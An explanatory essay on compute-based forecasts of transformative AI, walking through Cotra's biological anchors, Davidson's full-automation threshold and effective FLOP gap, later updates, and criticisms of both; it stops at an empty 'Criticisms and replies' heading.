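# What the AI capabilities of 2023–2026 imply for the compute needed to build transformative AI

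## What does a compute requirement for transformative AI mean?

A compute requirement for transformative AI is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations it would take to train an AI system with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. During training, a program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, over a very large set of examples until it does a task well. "Compute" means the arithmetic this takes. Nobody knows the true figure, so forecasters give a range and then estimate when a company could afford that much compute, which gives them a rough date for transformative AI.

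Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, researchers at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimates. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much compute transformative AI (TAI) might need. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) builds on her work to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the economy's mental work to being able to do all of it.

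In a 2022 guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave several reasons for counting compute (arithmetic operations) rather than ideas or data. Compute has a standard unit, while data and algorithms have none. Many designs that now work well are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on much more hardware. Compute had also grown about 10-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms had improved 44-fold since 2012. Holden Karnofsky, who explained the method to lay readers, saw a weakness in this reasoning. A developer with enough chips still has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the task that matters. Karnofsky acknowledged in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this last step might be prohibitively hard.

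### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Writers use powers of ten for large counts, so 1e26 means 10 to the power 26. FLOP measures total computation and FLOP per second measures speed, so a chip that runs at 1e15 FLOP per second performs about 8.6e19 FLOP in a day. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Going from 1e24 to 1e27 is a thousandfold increase, or three OOMs, and half an OOM is roughly a factor of three.

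Training compute is the number of operations that developers perform to train a model. Google, for example, used about 2.5e24 FLOP to train PaLM, a 2022 large language model. Training compute is also called physical compute, to distinguish it from a figure adjusted for improvements in methods.

The adjustment is necessary because the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year, a trend called algorithmic progress. According to Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which refits Davidson's model to newer data, a developer in 2024 needed about a tenth as much physical compute as in 2022 to reach the same level of ability.

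Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic progress since a stated year. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten FLOP with 2020 software. A 2025 training run of 1e26 physical FLOP would then be 1e27 effective FLOP.

A compute requirement has no clear meaning without a base year, the year whose algorithms it assumes. Cotra and Davidson both use 2020. When Davidson writes that a system able to do all cognitive tasks would take 1e36 FLOP, he means 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which by his illustrative exchange rate would be 1e35 physical FLOP in 2025. Other forecasters use other years. One of them, in the discussion under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, centres his estimate for transformative AI on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Comparing that estimate with a 2020 figure requires first multiplying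 it by the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and 2023.

All of this rests on Davidson's explicit assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough in 2020, if experts had been given two to five years to experiment with it, and that later software only reduces that amount. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this assumption because he expected a change of method that could not be expressed as a reduction in the compute old methods need, much as no budget would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900. Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found no such break so far. He concluded that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more compute and steady gains in efficiency, though he does count one change in the trend around 2024, when developers began to have models use much more computation while answering.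 If he is right, effective compute is still a usable scale, but Yudkowsky's objection would apply in full if a later advance turned out to be impossible with 2020 methods and any amount of compute.

### From a requirement to a date

A compute-based forecast has two halves. One is the requirement, which forecasters express as a probability distribution over effective compute, because they are unsure of it by many orders of magnitude. The other is availability, the effective compute that the largest training run will reach in each future year. Davidson writes availability as a product:

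effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Since the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets all push the same line upward.

The chance that developers can train the system by a given year is then the chance that the requirement is below the compute available that year. For example, the estimate of 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the requirement is normally distributed on a log scale, a largest run of 1e29 effective FLOP is one standard deviation below the median and has about a 16% chance of being enough. The chance is 50% at 1e32 and about 84% at 1e35. A projection of when training runs will reach those sizes gives a year for each probability.

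Cotra's model estimates when an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, which can differ from when the technology arrives. Regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could delay the technology, so she thought the model gave too much probability to early dates. A cheaper route than brute-force training could bring it sooner, so she thought the model's later dates were too cautious.

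### Two ways to move the same date

Suppose the largest run so far used 1e26 effective FLOP, transformative AI needs 1e34, and effective compute grows by half an OOM a year. Closing the eight-OOM gap would take 16 years. As the table shows, new evidence could halve that time either by lowering the estimated compute requirement or by raising the estimated growth rate.

| Case | Requirement | Growth per year | Gap | Years to cross |
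|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 1e34 FLOP | 0.5 OOM | 8 OOMs | 16 |
| Lower requirement | 1e30 FLOP | 0.5 OOM | 4 OOMs | 8 |
| Faster growth | 1e34 FLOP | 1 OOM | 8 OOMs | 8 |
| Both changes | 1e30 FLOP | 1 OOM | 4 OOMs | 4 |

The date alone doesn't show whether the requirement is lower or growth is faster, but the difference matters if growth runs out. If nobody could pay for a run beyond 1e31 effective FLOP, transformative AI would still arrive with the lower requirement, but with faster growth alone it would stall three OOMs short. Such a limit is plausible, because Crox estimates that physical compute can keep growing at its present pace only until about 2030, after which a leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for each new generation.

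Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy in 2040. Crox replaced its growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 OOM) with about 12-fold (1.1 OOMs), which moved the date to late 2034. Separately, he cut the requirement from 1e36 to about 2e32 effective FLOP because he judged that models of late 2024 could already automate a small share of AI research. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. As in the table, the combined shift is smaller than the sum of the separate ones, because faster growth saves less time when the requirement is lower.

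Alexander uses Crox's work to tell a simpler story, in which Cotra and Davidson had the requirement about right but "got killed on algorithmic progress". By his figures, which differ somewhat from those in Crox's post, they expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. He adds that the corrected growth figures bring Davidson's model to 2030. Crox, however, reports that they bring it only to late 2034, and that the remaining years come from lowering the requirement. The best-known explanation of why the old forecasts ran late therefore overstates the role of growth.

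Changes in the available compute can also move a forecast, even if the requirement stays the same. Davidson used Cotra's distribution for the training requirement unchanged, but he assumed larger budgets, let AI speed up research as it improved, and allowed for very large amounts of computation to run the finished systems. His median date was 2043, ten years earlier than hers.

### Which AI is the estimate about?

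Estimates also differ because forecasters define transformative AI differently. Cotra defines a "transformative model" as a single trained model that, run as many copies, would change the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition does not specify what the model must be able to do, but she pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research.

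Davidson defines full automation as AI that can readily do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their work around the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain carries out, so part of a plumber's work counts. Davidson also distinguishes AI that could *perform* a task from AI that could *automate* it, which takes enough chips to run a copy in place of every person now doing the work. A training requirement concerns only whether the AI could perform the tasks.

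A narrower target is AI that can do AI research. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) came to think that automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI that made its own field progress many times faster would soon produce AI able to do the rest of science. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures, sets out several milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", which could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. A later one is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would make the project's human researchers obsolete. The model also includes a still more capable system, at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

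A model that can do every cognitive task can also do AI research, so automating AI research cannot need more compute than automating all cognitive work. Cotra gives two reasons to expect it to need appreciably less. First, a model for one field can be smaller, so each step of its training takes less arithmetic. Second, the tries can be shorter. If a model has to think for an hour before anyone can tell whether it did well, each try takes 3,600 times as much compute as a one-second try. Cotra calls this thinking time the effective horizon length, and the whole compute requirement scales in proportion to it. Davidson puts the difference between a ten-second horizon and a one-month horizon at about five OOMs. Cotra thinks AI development suits short tries because much of it consists of writing code similar to what the model saw in training. In 2020 she made a similar point about work such as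 customer-service calls, where a good reply depends mostly on what the caller has just said. She guessed that networks trained on short problems could take over or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work.

How much the lower target helps depends on what limits AI research. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update* objected that her argument treats human labour as the main limit, when many advances come from simple methods and massive compute, and "the computers still only go as far as they go". Cotra counts the automation of AI research as a lower bar for transformative AI, and so as a lower compute requirement. Davidson keeps full automation as his target and counts the same development as faster software growth, which affects the compute available rather than the compute required. Cotra and Davidson could therefore report different requirements even if they agreed on every fact.

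The compute estimates also don't depend very closely on how transformative AI is defined. Epoch AI's guide suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same biological quantities under a somewhat different definition, and Davidson applied her distribution to his own, more explicit target. A difference of one order of magnitude between two published estimates may therefore be weak evidence that the researchers disagree.

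### What recent models could change

Since Cotra and Davidson wrote, developers have trained models on roughly 1e25 to 1e27 FLOP. Some of these models reason through hard problems, write software and work for hours without help. Such abilities at that scale may be a reason to revise the requirement itself, or they may only reflect faster growth in compute and algorithms than forecasters expected. An early date isn't enough to tell which, for the reason in the table above. We need to compare what models can do at a known amount of effective compute with what the older estimates implied for that amount.

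Forecasters could lower the compute requirement if models do more at a given level of effective compute than expected from the estimates. They could keep the requirement and correct only the growth rates. Or they could raise it if models have passed amounts that might have been enough according to some estimates, but are still well short of transformative.

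## How did Cotra's biological anchors produce their estimates?

Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so Cotra estimated the compute required from the human brain, which proves that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. The estimate depends on what counts as "training" a brain. Counting one person's brain activity up to adulthood gives about 1e24 FLOP, while counting the activity of every animal nervous system since the first neurons gives about 1e41. Cotra treated such answers as rival hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. She estimated a compute requirement under each one and weighted it by how plausible she found that hypothesis.

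| Anchor | Biological quantity | Calculation | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to about age 32 | 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s, then × about 1,000 | 1e27 FLOP (1e28 after removing implausibly low values) | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Speed of the brain | F × H × K × P^α, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Speed of the brain | Same formula, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
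| Long-horizon neural network | Speed of the brain | Same formula, H from 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | Speed of the brain and size of the human genome | Same formula, P = 7.5e8, H from 1 to 32 years | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e16 s × 1e25 FLOP/s | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | | Requirement is higher than every anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

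All the figures assume 2020 algorithms. The table follows Cotra's own text. Epoch AI's guide gives slightly different figures, with a 15% weight and a median of 1e32 FLOP for the short-horizon anchor, and a 20% weight and a median of 1e37 FLOP for the long-horizon anchor.

### One lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. A brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP per second would perform 1e24 FLOP in that time. This was only about ten times the compute that DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft.

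Cotra then raised the figure by three orders of magnitude, to 1e27, partly because machine learning needs far more examples than people do. OpenAI, for instance, trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. A comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts also supported the increase, since the inventions tended to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make. Cotra acknowledged choosing three "somewhat arbitrarily".

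Even with this adjustment, the anchor left a substantial chance that less compute than AlphaStar used would have been enough to train a transformative model. Cotra thought this very unlikely, because AlphaStar's training cost about $1 million and companies would have spent far more if they had expected a transformative model in return. She set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to about zero, reduced it between 1e23 and 1e27, and left it unchanged above that. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and moved the lifetime median to 1e28. Forecasters can repeat the argument whenever a larger training run falls short of transformative AI.

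### A network that runs at the speed of a brain

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They take the speed of the brain from biology and the amount of training from experience with earlier neural networks. Cotra's formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time a person would need to take in the same amount of data. For a language model, a subjective second covers three or four words. H is the effective horizon length, which here is the length of one training example. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples that training requires.

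Cotra set F at about 1e16, ten times the speed of the brain, to allow for the inefficiency of 2020 designs. To get P, she noted that typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter per input, and that a model keeping pace with a person would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Multiplying these gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She chose a value of about 30, and dividing F by it gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. For the amount of experience, she used an exponent α of about 0.8, and K is 1,700 in one of her worked examples.

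These central values are enough to work through the long-horizon anchor, whose median horizon is one year, or about 3.2e7 seconds:

K × P^α = 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 pieces of experience

1e16 × 3.2e7 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e38 FLOP

Cotra's median for this anchor is 1e38. Replacing the year with the medium-horizon median of about nine hours gives 2e35, and the short-horizon median of 32 seconds gives 2e32. Model size and the number of training examples are the same in all three cases, so the millionfold difference between the longest and shortest horizons comes entirely from the length of each example. Cotra's published medians for the two shorter horizons are lower than these products because she combined a range of values for each term instead of multiplying the central ones.

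Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In her argument for a long horizon, she thought a transformative model would need to pick up unfamiliar skills as quickly as people do. Developers would have to train this ability directly through meta-learning, in which a model practises learning many new things. Evolution probably shaped the human ability over generations that lasted months or years, so each practice attempt might need to last that long too.

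She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward an early step that looks promising instead of waiting for the final outcome. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Some long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from a few long examples. OpenAI's bot for the game Dota 2 could train with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty, because its skill in close combat made up for mediocre strategy.

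A small model in Cotra's report shows how strongly the compute requirement depends on the mix of training data. Suppose some share of the data goes to the skills that take the least time, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take decades. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years, and the compute requirement is about 150,000 times higher. Nobody knew the right share. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later critique, concludes that the hypothesis is hard to use for quantitative predictions of training compute, though it may still give qualitative insight. This criticism is central to the estimate because horizon length alone accounts for a difference of seven OOMs between anchors.

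### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets the parameter count to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, rather than among the brains themselves. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon copy this, since each parameter would have to do millions of operations per subjective second. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of a larger network's training must involve long examples.

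Cotra also checked the genome anchor against a smaller goal, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game in about an hour. With the neural-network formula, she estimated that training it would take 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. If the genome set the number of examples, the cost would fall to a few million dollars. Researchers had tried and failed to build such a model, which she counted as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. Their failure would be unsurprising if training cost $200 million, because few people would pay that much for a program that learns video games.

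For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 1e16 seconds, by the rate of computation in all ancestors' nervous systems. She assumed that 1e21 ancestors were alive at a time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm, at 1e4 FLOP per second. She did not lower the result, although she thought engineers could improve on natural selection by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability.

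### From six anchors to one distribution

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the least compute that would suffice is roughly what that anchor implies. She took the long-horizon network as a cautious default and put the chance that it, or something needing less compute, would work at 80%. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected that developers could shorten a horizon of months to hours or days, but thought seconds or minutes less likely. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, and the medium horizon brings the total to 65%, so the median of the combined distribution lies in the medium-horizon range.

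The remaining 10% covers the possibility that the requirement is higher than even the evolution anchor implies. Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible but could not see a case for 50%. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar's training used less computation than she estimated evolution had performed in a single second, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the tiny jellyfish-like animals with the first neurons. When she converted the requirement into dates, she assumed that this 10% meant no transformative AI this century.

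To get the dates, Cotra assumed that compute prices would halve every 2.5 years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 18% in her best guess, 2% in a conservative version and 45% in an aggressive one.

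### What changed in 2022

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Some of her reasons change her estimate of the compute required, and others change her estimate of how soon developers can afford it.

| Reason | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Requirement: smaller model and shorter horizon |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Requirement: shorter horizon |
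| A "GPT-N" anchor for scaled-up language models | Requirement: horizon of about one second |
| Spending and research grow faster as AI becomes useful | Affordability |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Requirement: more confidence that one of the anchors is high enough |
| Compute in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed | Affordability |

The second reason removes her main argument for long horizons. Cotra had seen no evidence that meta-learning was starting to require little compute, but she now thought that models able to learn efficiently could come later, after short-horizon models had sped up AI research.

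The GPT-N anchor assumes that training a transformative model takes about as much compute as training a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. A language model's horizon is about one subjective second, compared with 32 seconds for the middle of the short-horizon anchor. By Cotra's formula, that difference alone would lower the short-horizon median from 1e31 to about 3e29 FLOP. She allowed for some further training by trial and error, as long as it needed much less data.

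The price correction matters less than the lower compute requirement. Cotra had assumed 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, and three adjustments of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 raised this by a factor of about nine. Her three growth rates together add about 0.4 OOM a year, so an extra order of magnitude brings the date forward by only two or three years. The top three reasons on her list all lower the requirement, which suggests that this caused most of the ten-year shift.

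Cotra did not publish a revised distribution, so we cannot say exactly how much her compute estimate fell. In her update she gave new probabilities for dates and said that the GPT-N anchor has "significant weight", but she stated neither the weight nor new medians. Forecasters who cite her compute requirement are therefore still using the 2020 figures, even though she had moved towards lower ones. Her revised date may still be too late. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten described current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

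### Early criticisms of the anchors

Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes her distribution for the compute required as so wide that it gives real probability to everything from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP. Barnett did not dispute how Cotra had built this distribution, but he objected that she had combined it with single guesses for future compute prices, algorithmic progress and spending, so her range of dates left out most of the uncertainty about affordability. He also expected compute prices to halve every three to four years at best. He thought that both corrections together would give a later date for transformative AI and a range so wide that the report taught him little. He still believed, as he had before 2020, that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

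One reader replied that adding uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so Barnett's point should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. The reader added that AI developers buy specialised chips, whose price for large training runs could fall faster than the price of computing in general. Barnett was right that single guesses understate the uncertainty, but effective compute has since grown faster than Cotra projected, so her model neglected the early dates. None of this changes the compute requirement.

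According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman's main criticism of an April 2020 draft was its "ecumenical" approach to the compute requirement, in which Cotra gives every hypothesis a share of the probability. The discussion of his review raises a Bayesian alternative, which treats several estimates as evidence about one quantity and gives the more precise ones more influence. Combining the lifetime and evolution anchors this way, with equal precision, would give a confident answer near 3e34 FLOP, which is far from both, whereas Cotra's mixture keeps both possibilities open. Her method makes more sense if the anchors are competing accounts of what training involves and at most one is right, which is how she defines her weights. However, the resulting distribution is so wide that its median depends heavily on weights she chose by judgement.

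In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for putting limits on when transformative AI is likely, which requires much less precision than naming a year. His argument supports using the anchors as a rough guide but gives little support to any particular median estimate.

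In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a language model called Chinchilla found that developers make the best use of a fixed amount of compute if they increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had assumed that data would grow more slowly than parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 to 30 tokens per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters would need about ten times as many examples as her formula gives, so she counted the result as a reason to expect transformative AI later.

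Readers of her update pointed out that this seems backwards. Developers could still use the old recipe, so discovering a better one cannot increase the compute needed for a given level of ability. The requirement rises only if the model has to be as large as a brain, as Cotra's neural-network anchors assume. One commenter argued that it could be smaller. An animal can get more training data only by living longer or by processing more each second, and both are very hard to change. Evolution may therefore have built brains that are too large for the little data they receive, and a much smaller network with far more data might match them. This would greatly lower the requirement, because under Chinchilla's rule both the compute per example and the number of examples shrink with the model. A network a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the compute.

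Another reader replied that total computation matters more than how developers divide it between size and data. He said a small network trained for longer would reach a similar level for roughly the same compute, though a large one would learn new things faster afterwards, which is closer to what people mean by intelligence. He added that Chinchilla's ratio comes from one type of network trained on unsorted internet text and may not hold elsewhere. A third reader argued that evolution is part of a brain's training, so brains have had an enormous amount of data, and the disadvantages of a large head have kept them too small for it. The second reader answered that the genome holds far too little information to carry much of that training.

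Chinchilla weakens the case for using the brain to set a model's size. The best reply defends the brain as a yardstick by counting total operations. The commenter estimates that a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 1e23 FLOP, and OpenAI used about 3e23 to train GPT-3. If he is right, the comparison supports the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5%, and counts against the neural-network anchors that dominate her estimate.

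## How did Davidson set the compute threshold for full automation?

Davidson took Cotra's median estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI, 1e35 FLOP, and raised it tenfold to 1e36 FLOP, because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build than AI that transforms the economy. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, which the 2023 paper summarises, he explains this step in a single footnote and gives no calculation for the size of the increase. His threshold therefore depends on the same judgements as Cotra's anchors, including her guess about how long each training example has to be.

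Davidson's threshold also rests on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 views, although she had moved towards lower compute requirements by the time he published. He had a reason to ignore her argument about automating AI research, since his target is AI that can do everything. But giving weight to her GPT-N anchor would have lowered his threshold.

Davidson's text gives a median compute requirement for full automation of about 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI coded his model and built a website for it (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*), and the site's *Monte Carlo analysis* page gives the same median with 2022 algorithms. Davidson assumed that algorithms for training a system capable of full automation double in efficiency every 2.5 years. At that rate, the choice of base year changes the requirement by less than a factor of two, which is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

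Davidson's 1e36 is the middle of a very wide range. To see how uncertainty affects the dates, he ran his model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, and drew the threshold from Cotra's distribution shifted up by one OOM. After the shift, the lifetime anchor has a median of 1e29 and the evolution anchor 1e42. He also assigned a 4% chance, down from 10%, that even evolution's computation would not be enough. Because his median was higher than some other people's, he repeated the exercise with a median of about 1e31, five OOMs lower, which moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2033.

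### Which tasks count, and for how much

The threshold is for AI that can "readily" perform all cognitive tasks, meaning organisations could profitably fit it into their work within a year. Suppose an AI can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. The AI can readily do the writing if staff can easily produce such plans, but not if the company would need several years to rebuild its procedures around the AI.

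The definition leaves out the cost of running the AI. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that a chip capable of 1e14 FLOP per second rented for about $1 an hour, so 1e15 FLOP per second, the speed of a brain, cost about $10 an hour and was getting cheaper. He expected AI to cost less than human workers soon after it could do their tasks, though he warned that heavy demand could raise chip prices and that the first AI to do a task might be expensive to run.

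Davidson measures the share of tasks an AI can do by weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. A task that took up 1% of working hours and paid twice the average wage counts for 2%. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers, so 1% of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year and 20% about $10 trillion. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, which suggested to him that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

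The drawback of fixing the weights at their 2020 values is that automation makes a task cheaper and so shrinks its share of the economy. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer gave machine translation as an example and suggested checking whether the model behaves similarly with weights from 2000 or 2010. Davidson acknowledged that the share would be hard to measure and that the economy keeps adding new tasks.

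### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is the factor by which training compute must grow to get from AI that can readily do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, which puts the training requirement for 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP. He chose 20% rather than a lower or higher share because one success, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for 5% of tasks, while AI that could do 50% might already be transforming the economy.

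No one had measured such a gap, so Davidson combined several kinds of indirect evidence. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he scored each kind from 1 to 5 for how much weight he gave it.

| Evidence | What it suggests about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Abilities of 2022 systems | Tighten that limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | More than 3 OOMs, probably about 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
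| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | More than 4 OOMs, probably about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | Probably 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | Probably about 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

The largest training run in 2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, and AI was nowhere near doing 20% of tasks. If full automation takes 1e36 FLOP, the gap between the 20% and full automation thresholds is therefore at most 11.5 OOMs. Davidson lowered this limit using a rough trend. The economic value of AI seemed to double every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold over the same period. If 2022 systems could already do 1% of tasks, reaching 20% would take slightly more than four doublings, and so more than four OOMs of compute. That puts the 20%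 threshold above 3e28 FLOP and the gap below 7.5 OOMs. Davidson didn't know how reliable the market figures behind this trend were.

The most direct evidence for the gap comes from comparing different kinds of task, because the gap is a difference between easy and hard tasks. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of language tests. The models would pass 90% on the easiest test four or five OOMs before the hardest, depending on the curve he fitted. Davidson lowered this to three, since Chinchilla's more efficient use of data would narrow it, then added two because paid work is much more varied than language tests. He also compared AlphaStar with OpenAI's first GPT model, which is about the same size. AlphaStar took around 2e23 FLOP to train and GPT-1 only 1e19. If some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of trial-and-error training, the gap could be several OOMs wider.

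To estimate improvement within one kind of task, Davidson started from the step between GPT-2 and GPT-3, an increase of about 300-fold in effective compute. He guessed that two more steps of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them, which is five OOMs, or four with Chinchilla's method. In Go, an intermediate amateur and the world champion are about 2,800 Elo points apart. Each doubling of training compute gained DeepMind's AlphaGo 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range took one to three OOMs. But Go is a single game, so its range shows little about how far apart different jobs are.

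Evidence from brains suggests a smaller gap. Davidson estimated from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold larger brain is about 24 such increases, or roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If a model ten times the size takes a hundred times the compute to train, as Chinchilla's rule implies, the gap is two OOMs. This extends a small correlation far beyond the size of any human brain. The reviewer also doubted that Chinchilla's rule applies here, since people with larger brains don't get more experience to learn from. Without the rule, the gap falls to one OOM. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours, and by similar reasoning the step from chimpanzee to human would be one or two OOMs. Rats would give four to six, if evolution could have bred them to do a fifth of human cognitive work.

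Davidson's final consideration is that jobs may need many of the same skills. If every job needed 90 of the same 100 basic skills, and a company couldn't usefully hand over part of a job until AI had 80 of the 90, AI could acquire most of the skills with almost no effect on work. Nearly all jobs would then become automatable at about the same time. The definition of "readily" strengthens this effect, because a task that takes years of reorganisation to hand over doesn't count.

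Davidson settled on a gap of four OOMs and said he would not be surprised by one or eight. His estimate rises with the compute needed for full automation, from two or three OOMs at 1e30 FLOP to five or six at 1e38 or more.

### What the threshold and the gap predict together

With these two numbers, the model gives the compute needed to automate any share of tasks. Davidson called his way of filling in the other shares "pretty hacky". The model divides the threshold by a power of the gap:

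compute needed = threshold ÷ gap^k

The exponent k is 0 for automating all tasks, 4/7 for half of them, 1 for 20%, about 1.2 for 10% and about 1.4 for 5%. Automation begins at k = 1.5. The table applies this rule to three pairs of values that Davidson used when comparing his dates with Cotra's.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Threshold 1e33, gap 3 OOMs | Threshold 1e36, gap 4 OOMs | Threshold 1e39, gap 6 OOMs |
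|---|---|---|---|
| Automation begins | 3e28 | 1e30 | 1e30 |
| 5% | 8e28 | 4e30 | 7e30 |
| 10% | 2e29 | 1e31 | 5e31 |
| 20% | 1e30 | 1e32 | 1e33 |
| 50% | 2e31 | 5e33 | 4e35 |
| 100% | 1e33 | 1e36 | 1e39 |

In the central case, the 1% mark is just above 1e30 effective FLOP, so going from 1% to 20% takes about two orders of magnitude more compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes four more. A model trained on 1e28 effective FLOP should therefore be unable to readily automate any appreciable share of work. If such a model could do 5% of tasks, worth about $2.5 trillion a year, the central case would be wrong, so forecasters can test the framework before full automation.

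The test is much less informative about the threshold itself. The second and third columns differ a thousandfold at full automation but less than twofold at 5%, so early automation does little to distinguish a threshold of 1e36 FLOP from one of 1e39. Early automation could also come from a wider gap instead of a lower threshold. If AI could do 5% of tasks at 1e29 FLOP, a gap of four OOMs would imply a threshold of about 3e34. But a threshold of 1e36 would fit just as well if the gap were a little over five OOMs, which Davidson considered entirely plausible. Crox's much lower threshold of 2e32, which he inferred from the abilities of late-2024 models, is ambiguous for the same reason.

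The rule also lowers the compute estimate for the easiest tasks when the estimate for the hardest ones rises, which it should not do. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but keeps the 20% mark at 1e32. The threshold rises to 1e39 and the gap to seven OOMs, so the 5% mark falls from 4e30 to 3e29. This is a serious flaw because it affects the lower end of the curve, which matters most for now as the only part current models can test.

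### Criticisms and replies

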